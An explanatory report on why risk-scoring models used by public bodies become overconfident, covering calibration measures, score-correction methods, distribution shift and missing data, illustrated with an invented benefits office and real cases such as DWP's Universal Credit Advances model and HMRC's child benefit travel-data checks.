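# Overconfident predictive models in public decisions: how flawed training data cause them, and how data removal, abstention and accuracy checks guard against harm

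## How a predictive model enters a public decision

A predictive model is a statistical program that uses records of past cases to estimate how a new case will turn out. Public bodies use such models to help decide which benefit claims officials check, which patients see a specialist and which families get a visit. The model gives each case a number, and a person or a rule usually makes the decision based on that number. A model is overconfident when its estimates are more certain than the outcomes justify, often because of gaps and mistakes in the records it learned from.

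Caseworkers, judges and clinicians have long used risk scores based on rules written by experts. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes a growing interest in learning these scores from historical data instead, in the hope of better accuracy. Some programmes use the predictions to target help, as *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) notes, while others use them to look for mistakes. US states are turning to AI to catch errors in food stamp applications, where accidental mistakes are common, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). There is still little independent evidence on how such systems behave in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, found comparatively few similar audits.

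### One request, from old records to a decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an outline of one such system. People who claim Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot pay their bills before their first payment arrives. Since 2021, a model has scored these requests for fraud risk.

The model learns from old requests. Each one has features, such as the characteristics of the claim, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs fit the labels more closely. If this goes too far, it pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1 and makes the model overconfident. When a new request comes in, the model returns a score, which DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes as the probability that the request is fraudulent. Confidence is the probability the model gives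 to its chosen answer. A score of 0.9 means "fraud" with confidence 0.9, and a score of 0.1 means "not fraud" with the same confidence.

Before a score can affect a decision, someone must set a threshold, the value above which the office acts. According to the magazine Counsel, DWP staff review claimants whose score from the Advances model exceeds the threshold. They look at the available information and approve or decline the request, and the claimant can appeal. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approved was one day.

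DWP does not publish the threshold, and Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields in the department's transparency record. A Dutch profile for detecting misuse of student grants is easier to inspect, because *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) prints its formula. The profile adds a factor for age to a factor that combines age with distance from the parents' home, then multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education, which is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational college, 1.1 for the higher levels and 1.0 for universities of applied sciences. A result of 80 or more puts the student in the top risk category. Suppose the first two factors add up to 70. A student at the lowest vocational level scores 84 and is in the top category, while an otherwise identical student at a university of applied sciences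 scores 70 and is not. These scores are not probabilities, so an 84 cannot be checked against how often the prediction is right, as a probability of 84% could be.

Official descriptions of these systems need careful reading. In October 2026 DWP told an MP, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The Advances model fits a narrow reading of that answer because it refers requests for advances rather than claims, and it sends them to staff for review rather than to investigators.

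### What accuracy hides

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a benefits office receives 10,000 applications, of which 300 (3%) contain a serious error. The office wants a model to flag those 300.

A model that never flags anyone is right about 9,700 applications and therefore 97% accurate, but it is useless. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, makes the same point with a spam filter in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of an inbox is spam, a filter that labels everything spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

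Now take a model that catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the applications that have none.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 485 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,215 | 9,335 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

This model is right 9,395 times, so its accuracy is 94%, three percentage points lower than that of the model that flags nothing. The 485 sound applications it flags are called false positives, and the 120 faulty ones it misses are called false negatives. Recall is the share of real errors that the model catches, here 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 of 665, or 27%. Almost three in four people whose applications the office pulls out have therefore made no serious error. The model is still useful, because 665 applications drawn at random would contain about 20 errors, compared with 180 in the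 665 it flags.

The low precision comes mostly from the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of sound applications wrongly flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With $r$ = 0.6 and $f$ = 0.05, a base rate of 3% gives a precision of 27%. The same model would reach 53% at a base rate of 8.5% and only 2% at a base rate of 0.2%. Overpayment rates for real benefits span about that range. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, put overpayments in 2025–26 at 3.2% of all benefit spending, 8.5% for Universal Credit and 0.2% for the State Pension in its *Report on Accounts* (2026). Those are shares of money, and the share of claims with an error may differ, but the spread shows why an office can learn little about a model's precision on one benefit from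 its precision on another.

Even when a model beats chance, how often its flags are right depends on how common fraud is. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), a fairness assessment of the Advances model, reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in a random sample. If 3% of requests were fraudulent, about 9% of flags would be right; if 7.5% were, about 22% would be. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth. The department's top official told Parliament that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, gives a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024–25). "Fraudulent" here means that a member of staff refused the payment, and that judgement can also be wrong.

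A model's precision can also differ between groups. DWP found that the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were right only 0.58 times as often. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Unlike precision, calibration does not depend on the threshold. A model is calibrated if its scores match the share of cases that prove positive, so about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 should be positive. The invented office can check this by sorting its 10,000 applications into bins by score and comparing the mean score in each bin with the share that reviewers eventually found positive. Its threshold is 0.5, so the bottom two rows contain the 665 flagged applications.

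| Score | Applications | Mean score | Serious errors found | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 9,085 | 0.01 | 90 | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 250 | 0.12 | 30 | 12% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 365 | 0.65 | 60 | 16% |
| Above 0.8 | 300 | 0.90 | 120 | 40% |

The scores are almost exactly right below the threshold but far too high above it. The scores of the flagged applications add up to about 507 expected errors, but reviewers found 180. This is overconfidence, which means that a model's confidence is higher than the share of such answers that turn out right.

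The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, which Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, defines as a weighted average of the gaps across bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|b_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases, acc is the share of the model's answers in the bin that are right, and conf is the model's mean confidence in those answers. For the flagged bins, acc is the last column of the table and conf is the mean score. For the unflagged bins, the model's answer is "no error", so acc and conf are each one minus the corresponding value in the table, and the gap between them stays the same size. The two lower bins contribute almost nothing. The bin from 0.5 to 0.8 contributes 0.0365 × 0.49, and the top bin contributes 0.03 × 0.50. The sum is about 0.033.

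For the 665 people the office will contact, the scores are too high by 0.49 on average, even though the overall error is only 0.033. The overall error is small because the formula weights each bin by its size, and when positives are rare, nearly all the weight falls on easy negatives. Wang also lists the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any single bin. Here it is 0.50, which is a better warning of the problem.

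The choice of bins can also hide the problem. If the office had sorted applications by confidence instead of by score, the 300 top-scored flags would have shared a bin with more than 9,000 unflagged applications. The bin's mean confidence would be about 98% and its accuracy about 97%, so the model would look nearly right. To find out whether its flags are overconfident, an office has to examine them separately.

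Correcting the scores would change what the office does, even though the model would be no better at telling faulty applications from sound ones. If each flagged application were scored at the true error rate of its bin, 0.16 or 0.40, none would reach the 0.5 threshold and the model would flag nobody. To keep checking these applications, the office would have to say openly that it is willing to check one on a 16% chance of error. That may be a sensible policy, but it differs from checking people who are "65% likely" to have made an error, and it would probably lead to a different kind of letter.

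The office could also raise the threshold to 0.8. It would then flag only 300 applications, with a precision of 40%, and recall would fall from 60% to 40%.

Some safeguards use confidence directly. With abstention, the model gives no prediction when its confidence in a case is too low. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies this under the name selective prediction. With deferral, the case passes to a person to decide. Overconfidence undermines both. If the office set its model to abstain below 0.8 confidence, all 300 flags in the top bin would still go through, and 180 of them would be wrong.

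### When live cases differ from past ones

A model that is well calibrated on old cases can also be badly calibrated on new ones. This can happen under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. The ICO points out that accuracy is usually measured on held-back data from an existing population, but a system in use is applied to new and changing populations, including people who adapt their behaviour to it.

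A British scheme for checking housing benefit shows how far results in use can fall below what an office expected, although its scoring tool does not use machine learning. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), DWP adopted the tool after a pilot in which 64% of the cases flagged as high risk were receiving the wrong amount. In the three years that followed, the figure was 37%, 34% and 37%. The published numbers do not reveal the cause. The cases may have changed, or the pilot may have been unrepresentative from the start. Either way, councils were sending out roughly two unnecessary reviews for every useful one, where the pilot had promised the reverse. (Amsterdam's trial of its Smart Check welfare model on live applications was an attempt to find out such things before adoption.)

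The scheme still recovered £2.71 for each pound spent on full reviews in 2021–22, and it continues. But in *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, DWP has asked Cheshire East Council to review every standard pension-age claim from people who do not receive Pension Credit in 2026–27, so no risk score is needed to choose among those claims.

### Why false confidence costs more in public decisions

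If an online shop's model gives a 90% probability that a customer wants a kettle, and is wrong, the shop loses a little space on a web page. The customer can ignore the suggestion, or go to another shop if the suggestions are always bad. A benefit claimant who is wrongly flagged has no other benefits office to go to. They receive a demand for documents from the body that pays their rent, and ignoring it can be disastrous.

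The London borough of Wandsworth reviewed one claimant's housing benefit and ended it when she did not supply the proof of income and more than a year of Universal Credit calculations it had asked for. She fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent. Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* reports that her barrister suspected the housing benefit algorithm had prompted the review, but does not confirm it. Her only remedy was to ask the council to reconsider on the ground of official error and, if it refused, to go to court. People who depend on means-tested benefits are among those least able to afford court, so many such errors may never come to light.

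Sources disagree about how common such harm is. The Guardian also quotes an inquiry by the information commissioner into 11 local authorities, which found no evidence that algorithms in welfare had harmed claimants or caused them financial loss. The charity Turn2us interpreted the housing benefit figures differently and called on the government to work with claimants on its automated systems.

A high risk score can do harm even where an official makes every final decision, because it can change how the official reads the file. A missing payslip that would look like an oversight in an ordinary application can look like concealment in one marked "90% risk". Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describes over-reliance on a risk score as one of the predictable ways fraud examiners make decisions under pressure, and argues that agencies should test how people use a tool as well as whether the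 model is accurate. To guard against this problem, DWP does not show the risk rating to staff who review advance requests or tell them that a model sent them the case, and it mixes some low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones.

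## Why training pushes scores towards certainty

A score determines whose file staff open, even if they never see the score. Training itself causes some of the overconfidence in scores, and can do so even when the records are complete and correctly labelled.

### The log loss

Training needs a measure of how far a score is from the recorded outcome. The usual one is the log loss. For a case with score $p$ and label $y$, where $y$ is 1 for a serious error and 0 for none, it is

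$$\ell(p,y) = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A faulty application scored 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one scored 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. If the application is sound, the same scores give losses of 2.3 and 4.6. Over a very large number of cases, this loss favours calibrated scores. If 40% of applications that look alike are faulty, their average loss is lowest when the model scores them all 0.4. But training minimises the loss on a limited set of past cases, and a flexible model can fit those too closely.

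Most models compute a logit, $z$, which can be any number, and then turn it into a score with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Suppose a model gives every faulty application in its training data a positive logit and every sound one a negative logit. Its accuracy on those cases is already 100%, but doubling all the logits still lowers the loss without changing any of its answers.

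| Logit of a faulty application | Score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits always lower it a little further. Boosted trees, a popular model for tabular records, build up their logits by adding small decision trees one at a time. As Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) explain in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, each new tree approximates the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For the log loss, that direction is the label minus the score. If a faulty application is labelled 1 and already scored 0.98, the difference is 0.02, and the next tree tends to push its logit up again. Developers can limit this effect by capping the number of trees or penalising extreme predictions.

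The large logits are a problem on new cases. Perhaps 40% of applications with irregular pay and a late payslip contain an error, but a flexible model can use incidental details, such as the day of the claim, to classify each of these applications in the training data correctly. The model then gives next month's applications extreme scores too, even though those details don't help predict which of them contain errors.

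*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that better-chosen scores could remove without changing how the model groups cases. Refinement error is the rest, which remains because the model cannot fully tell the classes apart. In the invented office's top bin, 40% of applications were faulty. Scoring every application in the bin 0.90 would give an average loss of 1.42, while scoring them all 0.40 would reduce it to 0.67, so more than half of the loss is calibration error.

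Calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times in training. If a developer stops when their total is lowest, the model is already miscalibrated but could still have become better at telling cases apart. Berta and colleagues recommend training until refinement error is lowest, then correcting the scores.

### From the networks of 2017 to current models

Overconfidence became a prominent research topic after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested the large image classifiers of the time in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Research from 2005 had found neural networks typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. On a task with 100 classes of pictures, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. Late in the training of a variant of the large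 network, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the probabilities it gave for those pictures got worse, as measured by log loss. Bigger networks and weaker penalties on large weights were associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown a cause.

Many current models are better calibrated than older ones. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, because they have less opportunity to overfit particular cases. Training on tabular data usually goes over the same records many times, so overconfidence remains a problem there.

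How bad the problem is depends on the model. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 classifiers on yes-or-no tabular tasks. Before any correction of the scores, TabICL had the best average rank for log loss. It is a tabular foundation model, trained in advance by its developers on many artificial tables. CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, came second. Naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models tended to do worse than a dummy model that gives every case the base rate. The dummy model came first on one measure that assesses only calibration. An office that gave every application the base rate, say 0.03, would be perfectly calibrated but could not use the scores to choose which applications to check.

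Evidence conflicts on whether foundation models or boosted trees give more reliable confidence. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for foundation models, reports an expected calibration error below 0.05 for the TabPFN model and often above 0.08 for the ensemble models it was compared with. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, favour boosted trees. They had each model return a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, then grouped cases by set size and looked at the worst group. Across 112 datasets, that group's sets contained the right answer about 50% of the time for foundation models and 54% for boosted trees, a small gap given how much the datasets varied. On 20 artificial datasets with noisy, overlapping classes, the figures were 61% and 84%. The two papers' results are compatible because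 expected calibration error averages over all cases, while the second test measures only the worst group. The test on noisy data is probably the better guide for outcomes as hard to predict as benefit errors.

### Shrinking the logits

If the logits are too large, an office can shrink them after training. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, $T$:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model did not train on.
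2. Run the finished model on them and record the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on these cases when it divides every logit.
4. Divide the logit of each future case by the same $T$.

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 reduces it to 2 and the score to 0.88. The same division raises the score for a logit of −4 from 0.02 to 0.12. The order of the cases stays the same, and no score crosses 0.5. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

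It would not rescue the invented office, because a temperature can only pull the top bin's 0.90 down towards 0.5, never past it to 0.40. Platt scaling, an older method, also shifts the logits:

$$p = \sigma(az+b)$$

The office would choose $a$ and $b$ by the same procedure. Berta and colleagues point out that such a shift is necessary when one class is much rarer than the other. With $a$ = 0.77 and $b$ = −2.1, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.40 and a score of 0.65 becomes 0.16, which match the error rates reviewers found in the top two bins. But the same formula turns 0.12, which was already right, into about 0.03. The office would then expect 6 errors among the 250 applications in that bin, where reviewers found 30.

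Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases, so it could match all four bins. This flexibility also lets it fit chance patterns in the held-out cases. On the 110-layer network, it left a calibration error of 5.0%, about four times that of temperature scaling.

Evidence that repairing scores helps tabular models is mixed. Berta and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved log loss on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases each. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of instances, while beta calibration, which uses a more flexible curve, improved it in 67.1%. The strongest models, including CatBoost, often got worse after a repair. This may be partly because setting cases aside for the repair leaves fewer for training. An office can check whether a repair helps by comparing repaired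 and unrepaired scores on cases that it used for neither training nor the repair.

### Cases unlike any in the records

Training computes the loss only on the cases in the training data, so it does not directly limit the score of an application unlike any of them. Suppose the highest rent in the old records is £2,000 a month, which gives a logit of 2, and that the logit rises by 2 for every further £1,000. An application with a rent of £5,000 then has a logit of 8 and a score of 0.9997. The scores are therefore closest to certainty at rents for which the model has no data. A temperature of 2 lowers the score at £5,000 to 0.98, but the score at £9,000 is still 0.9997.

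*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network generally becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its logits change linearly within each. An input that moves far enough in any direction enters a region it never leaves, so the gaps between the logits generally keep growing and confidence approaches 100%. Neither a fixed temperature nor a rule that rejects low-confidence cases can prevent this. The proof assumes that inputs have no upper limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. An office that sets no cap on the rents or savings it enters does not have that protection.

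Developers can change the network instead. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score rises above the others as inputs move away from the training data.

Boosted trees fail less dramatically. Malinin and colleagues explain that, for cases beyond the range of the training data, the trees repeat their prediction for the closest training cases. The £5,000 rent would get the same score as a £2,000 rent, with no sign that the case is unusual. In gaps within the data, the trees can predict arbitrary values.

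*Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) distinguishes between data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlapping classes, and knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty, which arises where training cases are sparse or unlike the case being scored. A single score cannot show which kind is present. If 40% of a thousand similar applications were faulty, the next one is uncertain because the recorded features do not determine whether it is faulty, and another thousand records with the same features would not help. More records would help a great deal if the office had only ever seen two applications from foster carers.

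An ensemble, a group of models trained with some random variation, can help to separate them. If ten models all score an application 0.5, they agree that it could go either way. If five score it 0.05 and five 0.95, the average is also 0.5, but the models disagree, probably because few training cases resemble this one. Malinin and colleagues measure the disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their averaged score:

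$$\text{knowledge uncertainty} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $\bar p$ is their average score, and $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The formula gives 0 for the ten models that agree and about 0.49 for the ten that are split.

Ensembles of ten boosted models were good at spotting strange inputs. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, disagreement among the models scored 89 on a scale where guessing scores 50, while a single model's uncertainty scored between 50 and 53. The test was easy because the strange inputs came from an unrelated dataset about songs, which differ from census records far more than an unusual claimant differs from other claimants. Ensembles were hardly better than single models at predicting their own mistakes on ordinary cases.

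Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a prediction is right when the models are alike. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combined six foundation models on 153 tasks and found them close to redundant. The best combination raised accuracy by 0.18% and needed 253 times the computing power. Another, which used logistic regression to merge the six outputs, had competitive accuracy but the worst log-loss rank of all the ensembles, because it sharpened the boundary between the classes and ruined the calibration. If every model in an ensemble learns from the same wrong labels, they can all be confidently wrong at once.

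### When the held-out cases mislead

Platt and temperature scaling depend on held-out cases, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later score. When they do, the correction also works well on new cases. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, fitted a temperature on half of a set of images, and the calibration error on the other half fell from 0.262 to 0.030. If held-out benefit records contain wrong labels, or if someone has filtered out the difficult cases, scaling fits the scores to the wrong frequencies.

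Even perfectly corrected scores can become inaccurate when the share of faulty applications changes. Say the office has corrected its top bin to 0.40, and a simpler application form then cuts that share from 3% to 1%. If the remaining faulty applications look the same as before, a score of 0.40 now means a chance of about 18%. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case with five models for chronic kidney disease. In the original data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in a second hospital sample. The calibration error rose by 0.67 to 0.75, even though the test used the best-calibrated version of each model. The researchers also had to fill in seven features for the second sample, so the change in prevalence was not the only cause.

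*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of calibration under distribution shift. It showed that calibration gets worse even where accuracy partly holds up, according to the summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). The problem persists in newer models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones, where one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the repair and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts a repair can leave scores worse than no repair at all. Gradual change also weakened repairs in the drug-research records studied in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025), where they helped less the further new data had moved from the held-out set.

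A shift can also make a model rank cases less accurately, and temperature scaling does not change the ranking. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used nine models to predict which children had raised blood lead levels. All nine ranked children less accurately when tested on households at a different level of poverty from those in the training data. Rabanser notes that calibration alone cannot fix such ranking errors, which matters for any office that wants its model to abstain on the least certain cases.

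A repair can work on average but fail for particular groups of people. Suppose half of the 300 applications in the top bin come from self-employed people and half from employees, and 60% of the self-employed people and 20% of the employees made an error. The corrected score of 0.40 matches the error rate for the whole bin, but it is too low for self-employed people and too high for employees.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) gave each hospital patient a set of possible outcomes, calibrated separately for patients who died and patients who survived. Among patients who died despite being in the lowest third for predicted risk, the set included death for none in one dataset and 1.5% in the other. Calibrating by risk group and outcome together raised those figures to 92% and 89%. But this method needs enough held-out cases in every group,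 and the smallest groups had 16 and 11 patients. The invented office has only 300 faulty applications, so dividing them equally among ten groups would leave 30 in each.

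## Missing data: absent fields, absent people and unseen outcomes

Recalibration fits scores to recorded outcomes, so it cannot correct for data an office never recorded. An application may have a blank field, a group of claimants may hardly appear in the old records, or an outcome may be unknown because nobody investigated. Any of these gaps can make a model overconfident.

### Why a field is blank

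Statisticians classify missing values by what makes a blank more likely. Here $X_{\text{obs}}$ stands for the values the office has, $X_{\text{mis}}$ for the values it lacks, and $M$ for the pattern of blanks.

| Type | The chance of a blank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(M)$ | A scanner skips one page in a hundred |
| Missing at random | $P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}})$ | Older applicants, whose age is on file, more often skip a question about online earnings |
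| Missing not at random | Depends on $X_{\text{mis}}$ even when $X_{\text{obs}}$ is known | People with large savings leave the savings box empty |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, since older applicants leave more blanks than younger ones. It means that the blanks are random among applicants of the same age, so the office can estimate a missing answer from the answers of others that age. This method fails for the savings box, because the people who filled it in have less money than those who did not. An office usually cannot tell from its records alone which situation it is in, because it would need the missing values to check. It could find out by phoning a sample of the people who left the box empty.

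### What a single guess hides

The simplest repair is to fill each blank with the average. Suppose 400 applicants are self-employed and 100 of them did not state their monthly earnings. The other 300 answers average £1,000, with a standard deviation of £600. The standard error, which measures how far this average is likely to be from the true one, is £600 divided by the square root of 300, or about £35. If the office enters £1,000 in the 100 blanks and treats all 400 values as real, the standard error falls to £26. With the same standard deviation, 400 real answers would have given £30. The £26 figure is too low because the 100 invented values are counted as real answers and, as they all equal the average, they also reduce the standard deviation.

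Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed, keeps the uncertainty in view:

1. Fill each blank with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the other fields, allowing for doubt about how the fields are related.
2. Repeat this to make $m$ complete copies of the data.
3. Run the same analysis on each copy.
4. Average the $m$ results and combine their uncertainty with Rubin's rule:

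$$T = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$T$ is the total variance of the averaged result, and its square root is the standard error. $W$, the within-copy variance, is the average of the squared standard errors from the copies. It measures the uncertainty that would remain if there were no blanks. $B$, the between-copy variance, measures how much the $m$ results differ, which they do only because of the blanks. The extra $B/m$ accounts for using a finite number of copies.

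Suppose the office makes five copies, with average earnings of £980, £985, £1,000, £1,015 and £1,020. Each copy has a standard error of about £30, so $W$ is 900. $B$ is 312.5, and $T$ is 900 + 1.2 × 312.5 = 1,275. The standard error is therefore about £36, close to the £35 from the 300 real answers, as it should be because the draws added no information. If another field, such as rent, predicted earnings well, the copies would differ less and the standard error could justifiably fall. But if high earners are the ones who leave the box empty, and the office draws from everyone else's answers, the average earnings in all five copies will be too low and $T$ will not reflect this error.

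The same approach can show when a model is overconfident about one person's score. Suppose an applicant leaves out a partner's earnings. If the average is filled in, the model scores the application 0.06. Five plausible values for the earnings give scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.73, which average 0.20. Using only the average earnings missed the chance that the partner earns enough to change the result, and a phone call could establish the actual figure.

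The method used to fill in missing fields may have only a small effect on calibration. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared three methods on a set of liver disease records. The simplest, which fills each field without using the others, gave consistently worse calibration than multiple imputation or the model's built-in method, but the differences were slight and the sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

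A model can also lose calibration when missing values are filled in one way during training and another way in use. In the simulations of *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), this happened to medical models when developers had used some other method and the clinic then filled gaps with averages, whatever the reason for the gaps. An office that trains its model with multiple imputation can therefore make its scores less accurate by filling gaps in live applications with averages.

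*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses multiple imputation to build prediction ranges meant to hold for any type of missingness. It fills gaps in the held-out cases using their known outcomes as well as their other fields, which gave better replacements in its experiments. An office that instead drops incomplete applications may exclude its hardest cases.

### The child benefit case

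HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants must live in the UK, but a family may not hear from HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after the family moves abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such families using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

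The Home Office picked out claimants who seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more. Its records came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The Home Office warned HMRC not to rely on the records alone to decide where someone lived.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll data for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. If they found any, they took no further action. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, stopped their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It judged 61% ineligible and took this high rate as support for stopping payments immediately.

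HMRC then decided not to begin the process with the payroll check. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The travel records also came to cover five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the wider scheme had begun. Between August and October 2025, it stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

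Many of the families had never emigrated. Some had cancelled a trip, while others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the records did not cover. HMRC also queried claims for children born after the supposed absence. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its own articles and The Guardian's with exposing the use of faulty travel data. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

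The National Audit Office compared the two stages using figures from April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%), before any enquiry | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

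By 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). Both numbers are uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it probably accepted some ineligible claimants. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. HMRC puts the savings at about £60 million. By April it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

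This was data matching, not machine learning, and there was no score that could be overconfident. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made the decisions to suspend payments. The error was still like filling a blank with a single guess, because the matching treated a missing record of a return journey as evidence that the family had not returned. Payroll data could have corrected many of those guesses, but the payroll system does not cover self-employed people. HMRC had also measured the pilot's 61% with the payroll check in place, so the figure could not justify stopping payments without that check.

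HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with ferry and rail records and a payroll check before any enquiry. It now suspends payments only if a claimant does not answer the first letter within a month.

### People the records barely cover

The travel data worked especially badly for Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of the UK and return by road through the Republic of Ireland. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. The overall share of eligible claimants would not have revealed this problem, because Northern Ireland made up only 3.5% of the enquiries and leaving it out changes that share by about one percentage point.

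A predictive model can fail a small group in the same way. Suppose 20 of the invented office's 10,000 old applications came from foster carers, who receive irregular payments from the council. Among other applicants, those with irregular payments often make errors, so the model scores the carers' applications 0.9. Only two of the 20 contain an error. The scores are too high by 0.8, but this adds only 0.0016 to the expected calibration error. Correcting them would also reduce the training loss very little, because the loss is an average over all the applications and the carers submitted only 0.2% of them.

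A more flexible model might make the opposite mistake. If all 20 carers' applications were sound, it could learn to score carers close to zero. But even if 10% of carers' applications contained errors, a sample of 20 would have none about one time in eight. Giving the 20 records more weight in training would increase their influence on the model but would not make them better evidence about other carers, so the office would still need more carers' applications.

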